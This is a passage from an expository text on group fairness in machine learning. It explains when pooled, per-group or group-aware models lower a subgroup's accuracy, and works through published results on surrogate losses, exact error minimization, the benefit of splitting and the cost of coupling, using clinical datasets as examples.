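Splitting has raised the group's training error from zero to 25%. The guarantee still holds for squared loss, which the procedure minimized and which fell from 16.69 to 2.31. Nearly all of the pooled line's loss comes from the person at x = 20, whom it classifies correctly. Their score is 4.88 when the label is 1, and squared loss penalizes scores that are too high as well as too low. A line that crosses zero between −1 and 1 either scores too high at x = 20 or is so flat that its scores at −1 and 1 are close to zero, and either problem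 increases the loss. In the pooled data, the second group's 100 people affect the fitted line more than the person at x = 20 does.

More data would not help. If half of the group's population were at −1, a quarter at 1 and a quarter at 20, a sample of a million people would give almost the same line, and the true error would also be 25%.

### Other surrogate losses

Logistic regression would classify these four people correctly, because its penalty for a correct answer shrinks toward zero as the score grows, but it fails on other data. Convex losses, which include squared loss and logistic loss, are bowl-shaped penalties that computers can minimize efficiently. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that for any convex loss, there are data on which some linear classifier makes almost no mistakes but the linear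 classifier that minimizes the loss gets almost everyone wrong.

A group of 100 people is enough to reproduce their construction. Forty-nine are at x = 1 with the label +1, 49 are at x = −1 with the label −1, one is at x = −100 with the label +1, and one is at x = 100 with the label −1. Predicting +1 when x is above zero makes two mistakes. Logistic regression predicts +1 when x is below zero and makes 98, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the size of the score, and the two extreme people's scores are 100 times as large as everyone else's. If the developer adds 1,000 people from another group, with 500 at x = 1 labeled +1 and 500 at x = −1 labeled −1, the pooled logistic regression predicts +1 when x is above zero. Splitting would therefore raise the first group's error rate from 2% to 98%. Real data are rarely this bad, but a few values entered in the wrong units could push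 a small group's model in the same direction.

Ben-David and colleagues also say that most common losses are safe when some linear classifier fits the data perfectly. This is true for logistic loss, but the four-person example shows that it is false for squared loss.

The possible damage is smaller when some classifier gets most people right by a clear margin. Ben-David and colleagues analyze the hinge loss, which is zero for answers that are right by a set margin and grows linearly as answers fall short of it. Suppose the developer scales the features so that everyone is within a distance of 1 from the origin, and some linear classifier puts all but 1% of people on the correct side by at least 0.1. Minimizing the hinge loss then gives an error rate of at most 11%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than about half of that. If the class of classifiers is rich enough to contain the best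 possible rule, minimizing the logistic or squared loss over the whole population also minimizes the error rate. But richer classes need more data, which small groups lack.

Classifiers trained with surrogate losses do fall short of the minimum error on real data. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, compared the most accurate linear classifier on each of six small datasets with the one that logistic regression found. The gap in training accuracy ranged from 0.4 to 7 percentage points. On held-out data, the exact method was still more accurate on all six, but by less than 3 points, and usually by less than its own accuracy varied from one test to another.

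Ustun and colleagues applied Zafar and colleagues' method, which trains the groups' classifiers together using a surrogate loss, to a dataset of 49,440 people in 12 groups defined by sex, immigrant status and marital status. They found that some groups would have done better with another group's classifier, even on the training data. They attribute such cases to outliers and to groups with too few examples.

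### Minimizing the error rate directly

Ustun and colleagues avoid surrogate losses by using integer programming, a set of methods for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They give each person i an unknown l_i that is 1 if the classifier is wrong about that person and 0 otherwise. With labels y_i of −1 or +1, features x_i and weights w, a slightly simplified version of their program is:

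minimize l_1 + l_2 + … + l_n
subject to M·l_i ≥ γ − y_i·(w · x_i) for every person i

Here γ is a small positive number, such as 0.0001, and M is a large one. If the classifier is right about someone, y_i·(w · x_i) is positive. As long as it is at least γ, the right-hand side is zero or less, and l_i can be 0. If the classifier is wrong, the right-hand side is positive and l_i has to be 1. M only has to be large enough for the constraint to hold whenever l_i is 1. A further constraint makes the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, which rules out setting them all to zero.

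For the four people in the least-squares example, a starting level of 0 and a weight of 1 on x satisfy every constraint with all four l_i at 0. This solution makes no mistakes, so it is optimal, and splitting no longer harms the group. If some mistakes are worse than others, the developer can multiply each l_i by a penalty, for example 5 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. The guarantee then applies to the total penalty instead of the error rate.

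The problem can take a long time to solve because it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Solvers typically use branch and bound. They first let every l_i be a fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the number of mistakes. They then fix some of the l_i at 0 or 1, recompute the bound, and discard any branch whose bound is no lower than the number of mistakes made by the best classifier found so far.

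Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* why this can be slow. In a closely related program, setting every l_i to 1/M satisfies all the constraints and adds almost nothing to the objective, so the lower bound is close to zero and the solver can discard very little. A leading commercial solver failed to solve several of their 100-person problems in ten minutes and solved none of their 200-person problems to optimality.

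Ustun and colleagues had more success, often training classifiers to optimality in minutes on datasets of about 3,000 to 63,000 people with up to 28 features. This may be partly because they added a constraint that any classifier is wrong about exactly one of two people who have identical features but opposite labels. In group A's symptom data, this means every classifier makes at least 50 mistakes in each of the four rows, or 200 in total, so a solver can stop once it finds a classifier with 200 mistakes. The constraint is useful when many people share the same features, as with short checklists of symptoms, but has no effect when everyone's measurements are different.

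He and Little's method doesn't need a general-purpose solver. They prove that, apart from some degenerate datasets, at least one of the best linear classifiers has a boundary that passes through as many people as there are features, so checking every such boundary is enough. With 150 people and three features, there are 551,300 boundaries, and they estimate a worst-case time of 1.2 seconds. With 1,000 people and 20 features, there would be more than 10^41, far too many to check. Neural networks are harder still. *Deep-ICE* (He and Miao, 2025) gives an exact method for small two-layer networks, but its worst-case time grows as N^(DK+1) for N people, D features and K hidden units, the network's intermediate calculations. For 100 people, three features and two hidden units, that is on the order of 10^14 steps.

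Direct minimization is therefore practical for linear models with few features, but not for something like an image classifier. A developer who can't use it can still train models in whatever way is practical, count each model's mistakes on each group's data, and give every group the model that makes the fewest mistakes on its data. In the least-squares example, the first group would get the pooled line. This ensures both rationality and envy-freeness on the training data with almost no extra work. With unlimited data, the same holds for new people, provided that group records are correct and the population stays the same. However, this method chooses only among the models the developer has trained, so it serves non-maleficence better than beneficence.

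## How much accuracy a group loses to a shared model

Given unlimited data, training a separate model for each group can't make a group's predictions worse, but it may improve them a great deal or not at all. Wang and colleagues show that the gain depends mainly on how much the groups' labeling functions disagree and how much their input distributions overlap. The gain is largest when the two groups have similar features but the same features go with different outcomes in each group.

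### Measuring the gain

Let L_g(h) be the average loss of model h in group g, where a higher loss means worse predictions. For two groups A and B, the benefit of splitting is

benefit = min_h max(L_A(h), L_B(h)) − max(min_h L_A(h), min_h L_B(h))

This is the earlier definition, with loss in place of the error rate. Wang and colleagues first allow any function of the features as a model, so the benefit depends only on the population.

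The pooled model here is the one with the lowest loss for the worst-off group. The benefit of splitting therefore measures the loss that remains even with the best pooled model for that group. An ordinary pooled model, which minimizes average loss, can give a group a much higher loss.

The main loss in the analysis is the gap between the predicted probability and the true one:

L_g(h) = average of |h(x) − y_g(x)| over the members of group g

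Here y_g is the group's labeling function. If a model predicts a 30% risk for patients whose true risk is 50%, the loss is 0.2. Each group's labeling function is a possible model with zero loss, so the second term is zero. The benefit is then the worst-off group's loss under the best pooled model. Nobody can calculate this loss directly from patient records, because they show who fell ill but not each person's risk.

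### Same features, different risks

Suppose groups A and B have the same distribution of features, and the risk of a disease is 0.2 for everyone in group A and 0.8 for everyone in group B. The features don't help tell the groups apart, so a pooled model might as well predict one number p for everybody. For any p between 0.2 and 0.8, group A loses p − 0.2 and group B loses 0.8 − p. The two losses add up to 0.6, so changing p only moves loss from one group to the other. The table compares four ways of choosing the prediction when group B is 10% of the population.

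| | Prediction | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled, lowest worst-group loss | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pooled, lowest average loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Pooled, lowest average squared loss | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.108 |

The second row shows that the benefit of splitting is 0.3. In the third row, the average loss is 0.9·(p − 0.2) + 0.1·(0.8 − p) = 0.8p − 0.1, which is lowest at p = 0.2, so the prediction depends only on group A's disease rate. The last row is closest to common practice, since squared loss and the loss used in logistic regression are both minimized by predicting the overall frequency of the disease, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above one half, nobody in group B gets treatment under either of these models, although four in five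 are ill.

The average loss is only 0.06 because group B, which loses 0.6, is 10% of the population. If group B were 1% of the population, the average would be 0.006, and group B would still lose 0.6. Wang and colleagues also define a version of the benefit that uses average loss, and prove that it can't exceed the minority's share of the population times the average disagreement among the minority's members. Here that limit is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the same as the loss in the table. They warn that this version can underrepresent the minority, and judging a pooled model by its overall accuracy can do the same.

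### Disagreement and overlap

The general result replaces the fixed risks of 0.2 and 0.8 with arbitrary labeling functions and allows the input distributions to differ. Let P_g(x) be the share of group g with features x, and let g′ stand for the other group. Wang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Split Classifiers on Group Fairness*, give a compact statement of the bounds, which needs four quantities:

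- D1(g) is the average of |y_A(x) − y_B(x)| over the members of group g.
- D2(g) is the square root of the average of (y_A(x) − y_B(x))² over the members of group g.
- TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |P_A(x) − P_B(x)| over all x.
- d(g), known as Marton's divergence, is the square root of the average, over the members of group g, of (1 − P_g′(x)/P_g(x))², counting only features that are rarer in the other group.

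D1 and D2 measure disagreement. TV and d(g) measure how far apart the input distributions are, and both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no features in common. The bounds are:

benefit ≤ ½ · max_g D1(g)
benefit ≤ min_g D2(g) · √(1 − TV)
benefit ≥ ½ · max_g [D1(g) − D2(g) · d(g)]

The benefit is at most half the average disagreement and falls to zero as the overlap disappears. It is at least half the average disagreement minus a correction that grows as the groups' inputs move apart.

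Each upper bound comes from a particular pooled model. One predicts the midpoint between the two labeling functions, so each group loses half the disagreement. The other weights each labeling function by how common the features are in that group:

h(x) = (P_A(x)·y_A(x) + P_B(x)·y_B(x)) ÷ (P_A(x) + P_B(x))

Where nearly everyone with features x belongs to group A, this prediction is close to A's true risk and less accurate for the few members of B. When the groups are equally large, the formula also gives the frequency of the outcome among people with features x. A developer with enough data can therefore approximate this model by ordinary training, giving each group the same total weight.

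The lower bound holds because, for any prediction h(x), the distances from h(x) to y_A(x) and y_B(x) add up to at least the distance between y_A(x) and y_B(x). If the input distributions are identical, the two groups' losses must add up to at least the average disagreement, so one group loses at least half of it. The upper and lower bounds then coincide, at 0.3 for the example above and about 0.17 for the earlier symptom data with 604 and 600 people, where the groups' inputs were also identical. More data or a better model can't reduce this kind of loss, because the bound covers every function of the features.

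### What happens as the groups move apart

Suppose the risks are still 0.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and the only feature is whether a person is under 60. The less the groups' age distributions overlap, the better age predicts which group someone belongs to.

| Under 60 in A | Under 60 in B | TV | Lower bound | Benefit | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
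| 70% | 30% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the best pooled model predicts 0.2 for people under 60 and 0.8 for everyone else. With the 90% and 10% shares, it is wrong by 0.6 for the tenth of group A who are older and the tenth of group B who are younger, so each group loses 0.06. The upper bound is more than four times too high here. The exact figures come from another expression that Wang and colleagues prove, which simplifies to

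benefit = max over w of Σ_x |y_A(x) − y_B(x)| · min(w·P_A(x), (1 − w)·P_B(x))

where w, between 0 and 1, is the importance a developer attaches to group A. At each x, the best pooled model for that w sides with whichever group has the larger weighted presence, and the other group bears the loss.

In the last row, the benefit is zero because the groups' inputs don't overlap, even though their labeling functions still disagree completely. Everyone under 60 is in group A and everyone else is in group B, so a pooled model can apply A's labeling function to people under 60 and B's to everyone else. It then gives exactly the same predictions as the separate models, without being given group membership.

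Adding features never reduces the total variation distance. A dozen body measurements may identify a patient's sex almost perfectly, so a pooled model that uses them benefits less from having sex as a separate input. The extra features help only if the model class is flexible enough to use the information.

Disagreement can also be large without affecting decisions. If the risk is 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, with identical inputs, the benefit is 0.15. But a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off of one half assigns yes to everyone in both groups, and separate classifiers would do the same. Separate classifiers help when the cut-off lies between the two risks, as with an operation that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 75%. Wang and colleagues prove similar bounds for squared loss and for a loss based on information theory, and disagreement and overlap play the same part in both.

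### When the model class is limited

Now suppose that pooled and separate models all have to come from one limited class, such as linear classifiers. Let h_A and h_B be the best models in the class for groups A and B, and let D(g) be the average of |h_A(x) − h_B(x)| over the members of group g. The bounds in Wang and colleagues then become:

benefit ≤ min_g D(g)
benefit ≥ ½ · max_g D(g) − TV − (3/2) · (L_A(h_A) + L_B(h_B))

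The upper bound follows from giving everyone group A's best model. Group A then loses nothing, and group B's loss rises by at most the average difference between the two groups' best models among its members. Swapping the groups gives a similar bound, averaged over group A's members, and the smaller of the two applies. If the best models are nearly the same, training a separate model for each group gains little, regardless of how the inputs are distributed.

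The lower bound is weaker. Two models' predictions never differ by more than 1, so half of D(g) is at most one half, and the bound is zero or negative whenever TV is at least one half. It is also zero or negative if the separate models' losses add up to one third or more. When those losses are large, Wang and colleagues advise changing the model class first, because neither pooled nor split models will be accurate.

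Unlike the earlier upper bounds, the new one doesn't shrink as the overlap disappears. A limited class may contain no model that treats the two regions differently. Wang and colleagues give an example, restated here with invented units. Suppose a blood measurement follows a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 and an average of 90 in group A and 110 in group B. The people above 90 in group A have a disease, as do the people below 110 in group B. Within each group, the measurement determines the outcome, so for yes-or-no models the loss is the ordinary error rate.

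A model with a single cut-off can classify each group perfectly on its own: "yes above 90" for A and "yes below 110" for B. A pooled model with a single cut-off can't exceed 50% accuracy for the worst-off group. A rule of the form "yes above c" is wrong for at least half of group B, since it either flags all the healthy people above 110 or misses all the ill people below it. A rule of the form "yes below c" is wrong for at least half of group A for the same reason. Moving the groups further apart doesn't change this limit.

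If the class also includes intervals, a pooled model can predict disease for values between 90 and 110. It is wrong only for members of group A above 110 and members of group B below 90, which is 2.3% of each group. If the group averages are 80 and 120, and the disease boundaries move to match, the error rate is about 0.003%. The table adds an even simpler class, in which each model gives everybody the same prediction.

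| Model class | Worst-off group's error, pooled | Worst-off group's error, split | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One cut-off | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Intervals | 2.3% | 0% | 2.3 points |

### What richer models can and cannot do

Wang and colleagues conjecture that a richer model class reduces the benefit of splitting when the groups differ in both their inputs and their labeling functions. The last two rows of the table fit the conjecture, but the first two show that the benefit can rise before it falls. As the class gets richer, separate models can exploit the difference between the groups before a pooled model can. A small benefit may therefore mean either that the pooled model is accurate for both groups or that no model in the class is accurate for either.

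For neural networks with one layer of k hidden units, Wang and colleagues prove that

benefit ≤ min_g D2(g) · √(1 − TV) + 2·r·C / √k

Here r is the largest distance between two people's features, and C measures how sharply the weighted pooled model given earlier changes as the features change. The second term accounts for using a network instead of an arbitrary function. Quadrupling the number of hidden units halves this term, but a large C can still make the required network impractically big.

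The first term doesn't depend on k and is the same bound as for unrestricted models. A larger network can't remove a loss that comes from people in different groups having the same features but different risks. Any useful model class allows such a loss, because it contains two yes-or-no models that disagree at some x. If everyone in both groups has features x, everyone in A has the outcome, and nobody in B does, then separate models make no mistakes, while every pooled model has an error rate of at least 50% for one of the groups. The remedy in a real case is to find a feature that explains the difference in risk, or to let the model use group membership.

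### False positives and false negatives

Wang and colleagues repeat the analysis for the false error rate, the higher of a group's false positive rate (the share of healthy people the model flags) and false negative rate (the share of ill people it misses).

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the example with risks of 0.2 and 0.8, training separate models gains nothing by this measure. Within each group the features don't distinguish the ill from the healthy, so a classifier that flags a share q of people has a false positive rate of q and a false negative rate of 1 − q. The higher of the two is at least one half whether the models are pooled or separate. Separate models still help a doctor a lot with estimating a patient's risk, but not with picking out the ill patients within one group.

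Computing this benefit from its definition would mean searching through every possible classifier. Wang and colleagues replace that with a search over a few weights. A pooled model has four rates to control, a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each group. Give each rate a weight, with u_g for false positives in group g and v_g for false negatives, so that the four weights add up to 1. Then define, for each x:

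cost of yes = u_A · Pr(x | healthy, A) + u_B · Pr(x | healthy, B)
cost of no = v_A · Pr(x | ill, A) + v_B · Pr(x | ill, B)

For given weights, the best pooled classifier picks the cheaper answer at every x, and the sum of the cheaper costs is its weighted average of the four rates. The lowest worst rate that any pooled classifier can achieve equals the highest value of this sum over all choices of weights. The sum is a concave function of the weights, meaning that it has a single peak or plateau, so a computer can climb to the top without getting stuck. In practice the procedure is:

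1. Train a model that predicts group membership from the features, and one model per group that predicts the outcome. Together these give the probabilities in the formulas.
2. Start with equal weights. Draw people from the data, and keep shifting weight in the direction that increases the sum.
3. Do the same for each group alone, with two weights, and take the higher of the two results.
4. Subtract that figure from the pooled result.

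Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two features, where they could calculate the true benefit. The boundary between ill and healthy was a straight line in each group, and rotating the two lines in opposite directions raised the benefit from 0 to 0.5. They drew 10,000 people from each group. The procedure recovered the benefit accurately when given the true probabilities. It was less accurate with probabilities estimated from the data, but still came closer to the true benefit than estimates from training the pooled and separate classifiers directly with any of three standard methods.

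The test suits the procedure well because the separate labeling functions are straight lines, which are easy to learn, while the best pooled classifier has a complicated shape that a linear classifier can't reproduce. On real data, the answer will be reliable only if the three models in the first step are well calibrated.

### Forty datasets

Wang and colleagues checked the bounds for limited model classes on 40 datasets from OpenML, a public collection. They followed a procedure from Dwork and colleagues for datasets that don't record a suitable group. The procedure makes each categorical feature binary by coding its most common value as 1 and all others as 0, then uses the first binary feature as the group. Dwork and colleagues call such experiments "semi-synthetic" because the data are real but the groups are stand-ins.

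Each group had between 8,000 and 10,000 examples, enough to keep overfitting from dominating the comparison. Wang and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees of depth 7, which apply up to seven tests before making a prediction. For the pooled model, they adjusted each group's weight to reduce the worst-off group's loss. They then measured how often the two groups' own models disagreed. To estimate the total variation distance, they trained a small neural network to predict the group from the other features.

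| Groups' own models | Input distributions | Benefit of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Any | Small in every dataset |
| Different | Similar | Large in both datasets of this kind |
| Different | Different | Noticeable in every dataset with logistic regression, small in some with trees |

The first two rows agree with the bounds, although only two datasets support the second. The bounds don't settle the third case, and the results there fit the conjecture about richer models. A tree can split on a feature that largely reveals the group and then use different rules on each branch, whereas a logistic regression without added features must apply the same weights to everyone. But trees and logistic regressions differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence about richness.

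The experiment also provides little evidence of how often pooling reduces accuracy for groups of people. One of the two datasets with a large benefit from splitting is *airlines* (Bifet and Ikonomovska, 2014), which lists 539,383 flights for predicting delays. Its first categorical feature is the airline, so the two "groups" are the flights of the most common airline and those of the other 17. Splitting presumably helps because the same route and departure time carry different risks of delay at different airlines. The dataset is a good test of the mathematics, but lower accuracy for one airline's flights doesn't harm anyone in the way that concerns a hospital.

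*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports how a model's accuracy on a group changes with that group's share of the medical images used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays from real patients, accuracy for older patients was the same whether all or none of the fine-tuning images came from older patients. One would expect this if the same signs indicate disease at every age, and a separate model for older patients would then offer little benefit.

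In HAM, a collection of skin lesion images, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. The theory allows two explanations. Lesions from that source may have different diagnoses from similar-looking lesions elsewhere, in which case a pooled model would be less accurate for some group than a separate model, however many images it was trained on. Or the source's images may look unlike the others, in which case a flexible model trained on all the sources could classify them without any loss of accuracy. Leaving a group out of the data can lower accuracy in either case, so to distinguish them a developer would have to include the group and compare the pooled model with a separate model for that group.

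## Adding group membership as an input to one model

A coupled model takes group membership as an input but keeps its other weights the same for everyone. Training sets those weights to reduce the total number of mistakes, which can increase one group's mistakes even with unlimited data.

### When shared weights can't suit both groups

Ustun and colleagues give an example with one feature and two groups of 100 people. Here the feature is a symptom and the label is a disease.

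| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the symptom | 50 ill | 50 healthy |
| With the symptom | 50 healthy | 50 ill |

Separate linear classifiers make no mistakes. Group A's predicts disease in people without the symptom, and group B's predicts it in people with the symptom. A coupled linear classifier has to use one formula,

score = a + w·x + b·s,

where x is 1 for people with the symptom, s is 1 for members of group B, and a score above zero means yes. To be right about everyone, it must give the two ill cells scores above zero. Those scores are a and a + w + b. It must also give the two healthy cells, whose scores are a + w and a + b, scores of zero or less. But each pair of scores adds up to 2a + w + b, which can't be both above zero and not above zero. At least one cell therefore gets the wrong answer, and any coupled linear classifier misclassifies at least 50 of the 200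 people.

The best coupled classifiers make exactly 50 mistakes, all in one group, so that group has an error rate of 50% and the other has an error rate of zero. Every pooled classifier makes 100 mistakes on these people, so adding the group input still helps overall, but one group gets a much worse model than it could have had.

A coupled model can also be worse for a group than the pooled model. Suppose a blood test gives a low, middle or high result.

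| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 ill | 20 healthy |
| Middle | 60 ill | 30 ill |
| High | 30 healthy | 50 ill |

The best pooled linear classifier predicts disease for middle and high results. It makes 40 mistakes, all in group A. A coupled classifier can use a different cut-off for each group, but a higher result has to count toward disease in both groups or against it in both. If it counts toward disease, the best cut-offs give 30 mistakes. If it counts against disease, the classifier can get everyone in group A right. Its best cut-off for group B then predicts disease for everybody, which gives 20 mistakes, so training produces this second classifier.

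| | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 40% | 0% | 40 |
| Coupled model | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| Separate models | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Adding group membership has halved the total but made group B worse off. The result would be the same with a million people in the same proportions. The coupled model could have matched the pooled one by ignoring the group input, so its total can't be higher than the pooled model's, but training doesn't keep group B's share of that total from rising.

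### The cost of coupling

Dwork and colleagues define a measure of how much accuracy a model class can lose by sharing weights. Let L be the average loss over the whole population. Then

cost of coupling = max over populations of (lowest L of any single model − lowest L of any set of separate models)

All the models come from the same class, and the single model may use group membership as an input. The cost of coupling describes the worst population for the class, whereas the benefit of splitting compares separate models with a group-blind one on a given population.

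If the cost is φ, there is a population on which any single model the developer picks gives at least one group a loss at least φ higher than another model in the class would. The overall loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so if separate models lower that average by φ, they must lower at least one group's loss by φ or more.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the cost is at least 1/4 for three common classes of models. For linear classifiers, the symptom example is enough to show this, since 50 mistakes in 200 is an error rate of 1/4. Linear regression gives the same figure on the same data if the labels are coded as 0 and 1. The best single line predicts 1/2 for everyone, which gives a squared error of 1/4, while separate lines fit perfectly.

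The third class is decision trees with a limited number of leaves, the end points at which a tree makes its predictions. A tree can test group membership first and then apply different rules to each group, but each group then gets only part of the permitted leaves. Suppose there are s symptoms, and people in group A are ill if they have an odd number of them, while people in group B are ill if they have an even number. A tree for one group needs 2^s leaves, one for each combination of symptoms, and a tree for both groups needs twice as many. If the limit is 2^s, a single tree has to skip some tests. Any branch that skips group membership or one of the symptoms is right only half the time, and at least half the population ends up on such branches, so the error rate is at least 1/4. Without a limit, a single tree loses no accuracy compared with separate trees, because it can contain both of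 them.

The result extends easily to logistic regression and, with more work, to neural networks of limited size. However, these proofs use artificial populations, and the cost of coupling does not measure how often real groups lose accuracy.

### Age and sex in a test for sleep apnea

Suriyakumar and colleagues found losses of this kind in a model that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. They trained one logistic regression without age or sex and one with both. The second used one-hot encoding, which gives each category an input that is 1 for people in it and 0 for everyone else. The table shows the error rates on the training data.

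| Group | Patients | Without age and sex | With age and sex | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −1.0 |

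Adding age and sex to the model lowered its overall error rate by one point but raised the error rate for men under 30 and women over 60. These error rates are for the patients the model was trained on, so an unlucky sample of new patients can't explain the increases.

The increases amount to about three more mistakes among the older women and one or two among the younger men, too few to establish that older women in general would be worse off. Shared weights may not be the only cause, because logistic regression minimizes a surrogate loss, which can by itself raise a group's error rate.

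The encoding is one likely contributor. The model adds one fixed amount to the score of every woman and another to the score of everyone over 60, so a woman over 60 gets the sum of the two even if that sum is wrong for older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with 101 invented patients: 24 healthy young women, 25 ill young men, 25 ill older women and 27 healthy older men. With no other features, the pooled model predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. The best model with separate inputs for age and sex makes only 24 mistakes, but it misclassifies every young woman, while the pooled model classified them all correctly. This example has the same structure as the symptom example, with age as the feature and sex as the group. Giving each combination of age and sex its own input would remove all the mistakes.

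### Six clinical datasets

To find out how common such losses are, Suriyakumar and colleagues compared three ways of using group membership on six medical datasets. They tested the one-hot encoding, what they call an intersectional encoding, with an input for each combination of groups (such as "woman over 60"), and a separate model for each combination. The groups combined age and sex in five datasets, and age and HIV status in the sixth. They evened out the proportions of positive and negative cases across groups. They trained logistic regressions, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and small neural networks on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

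The table gives the logistic regression results on held-out patients. Each cell shows the change in the overall error rate compared with the pooled model, then the change for the group that did worst, both in percentage points. A plus sign means more mistakes.

| Prediction | Patients | One-hot | Intersectional | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | +1.0 / +9.6 | +0.7 / +7.8 | −7.0 / +7.8 |
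| Death after cardiogenic shock (eICU database) | 1,341 | +0.4 / +3.1 | +0.4 / +3.1 | +0.9 / +8.6 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock (MIMIC database) | 5,289 | −0.3 / +0.1 | −0.3 / +0.1 | −2.2 / 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | +1.3 / +6.8 | +1.3 / +9.9 | −2.6 / +8.4 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC database) | 25,366 | +0.2 / +2.5 | 0.0 / +0.4 | −3.2 / +0.6 |
| Death in intensive care (SAPS study) | 7,797 | 0.0 / +12.2 | 0.0 / +12.2 | −0.4 / +23.3 |
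| Groups significantly worse off | | 13 of 28 | 10 of 28 | 7 of 28 |

Adding age and sex as one-hot inputs, the usual practice in clinical models, lowered the overall error rate in only one dataset. With each of the three approaches, at least one group did significantly worse than under the pooled model in five of the six datasets. The exception was always the MIMIC data on cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart can't supply enough blood to the organs.

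Separate models had the best overall results, with a lower error rate than the pooled model in five datasets, and they harmed the fewest groups. They also caused the largest harm to any single group, 23.3 points for one of the groups defined by age and HIV status. Separate models can't harm a group when data is unlimited and training is exact, so the harm probably came from small group sizes and the surrogate loss.

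Some of the apparent harm is probably chance. The significance threshold was 10%, so about three of 28 separate tests would come out significant even if group membership made no difference to anyone. The heart disease figures are especially weak because they are based on a fifth of 181 patients, which is 36 people, or about nine per group. But 13 significant losses are far more than chance would normally produce.

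The one-hot models barely changed how well the test ranked patients within a group. Outside the small heart disease dataset, no group's AUC moved by more than 0.013, whereas separate models changed it by between −0.246 and +0.119. This would be expected from a linear model, because a one-hot input adds the same amount to the score of every older woman, for example, and leaves their order unchanged. Only a change in the shared weights can alter that order. Dwork and colleagues saw the same thing with a classifier trained to find pictures of people in suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits and 44 of women. Adding gender as an input didn't change which ten women it ranked highest. A one-hot input can correct a cut-off that is wrong for a group, but it does little for a group in which the same symptoms indicate something different.

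The random forests harmed fewer groups: 11 of 28 with one-hot inputs, 5 with intersectional inputs and 3 with separate forests, which is about as many as chance would produce. The neural network results are harder to interpret because the networks had only two small hidden layers, of five and two units. On the SAPS data, the pooled network was wrong for about 62% of patients, so even a large improvement over it means little.

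### Larger and newer models

A richer model can combine group membership with other features in more complicated ways, so it should have less trouble with shared weights. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) trained deep learning models on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, with and without age and race as inputs. The models predicted whether a patient would stay longer than three days. Adding the two attributes changed the error rates on 13,337 test patients as follows.

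| Group | Patients | Change in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | −0.63 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | −0.44 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | +0.26 |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | 696 | +2.16 |
| Everyone | 13,337 | −0.26 |

The pattern is the same as in the apnea table, with a small overall gain and losses in some groups. Adding age and race led to about 15 more mistakes among the 696 younger non-white patients. Cornelis and colleagues warn against relying on such figures. They calculate that, in the worst case, any test for an effect as small as 0.2 points on these data would be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The loss for younger non-white patients is about ten times that size, so the calculation doesn't show that it is noise. But when the models predicted the length of stay in days instead, adding age and race improved the predictions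 for all four groups, most of all for the younger non-white patients. So the same attributes can seem to help or harm a group depending on how the developer frames the outcome.

A user can give a large language model (LLM) a person's age or sex in the prompt, without retraining the model. This extra information can lower even the LLM's overall accuracy, whereas a coupled model that minimizes its training error can't make more total mistakes on the training data than a pooled model from the same class.

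This happened in several tests in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which measured how well LLMs reproduce the labels that people give to texts, for instance for sentiment or politeness. Adding a single fact about the person, such as gender, helped slightly at best, and in one comparison adding all the available facts at once made every model substantially worse. Lack of information in the attributes isn't a sufficient explanation. On one dataset, age was the most useful attribute for a simple trained classifier, yet adding it to the prompt lowered the agreement score of Gemma, one of the LLMs, from 0.248 to 0.152. (The score is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

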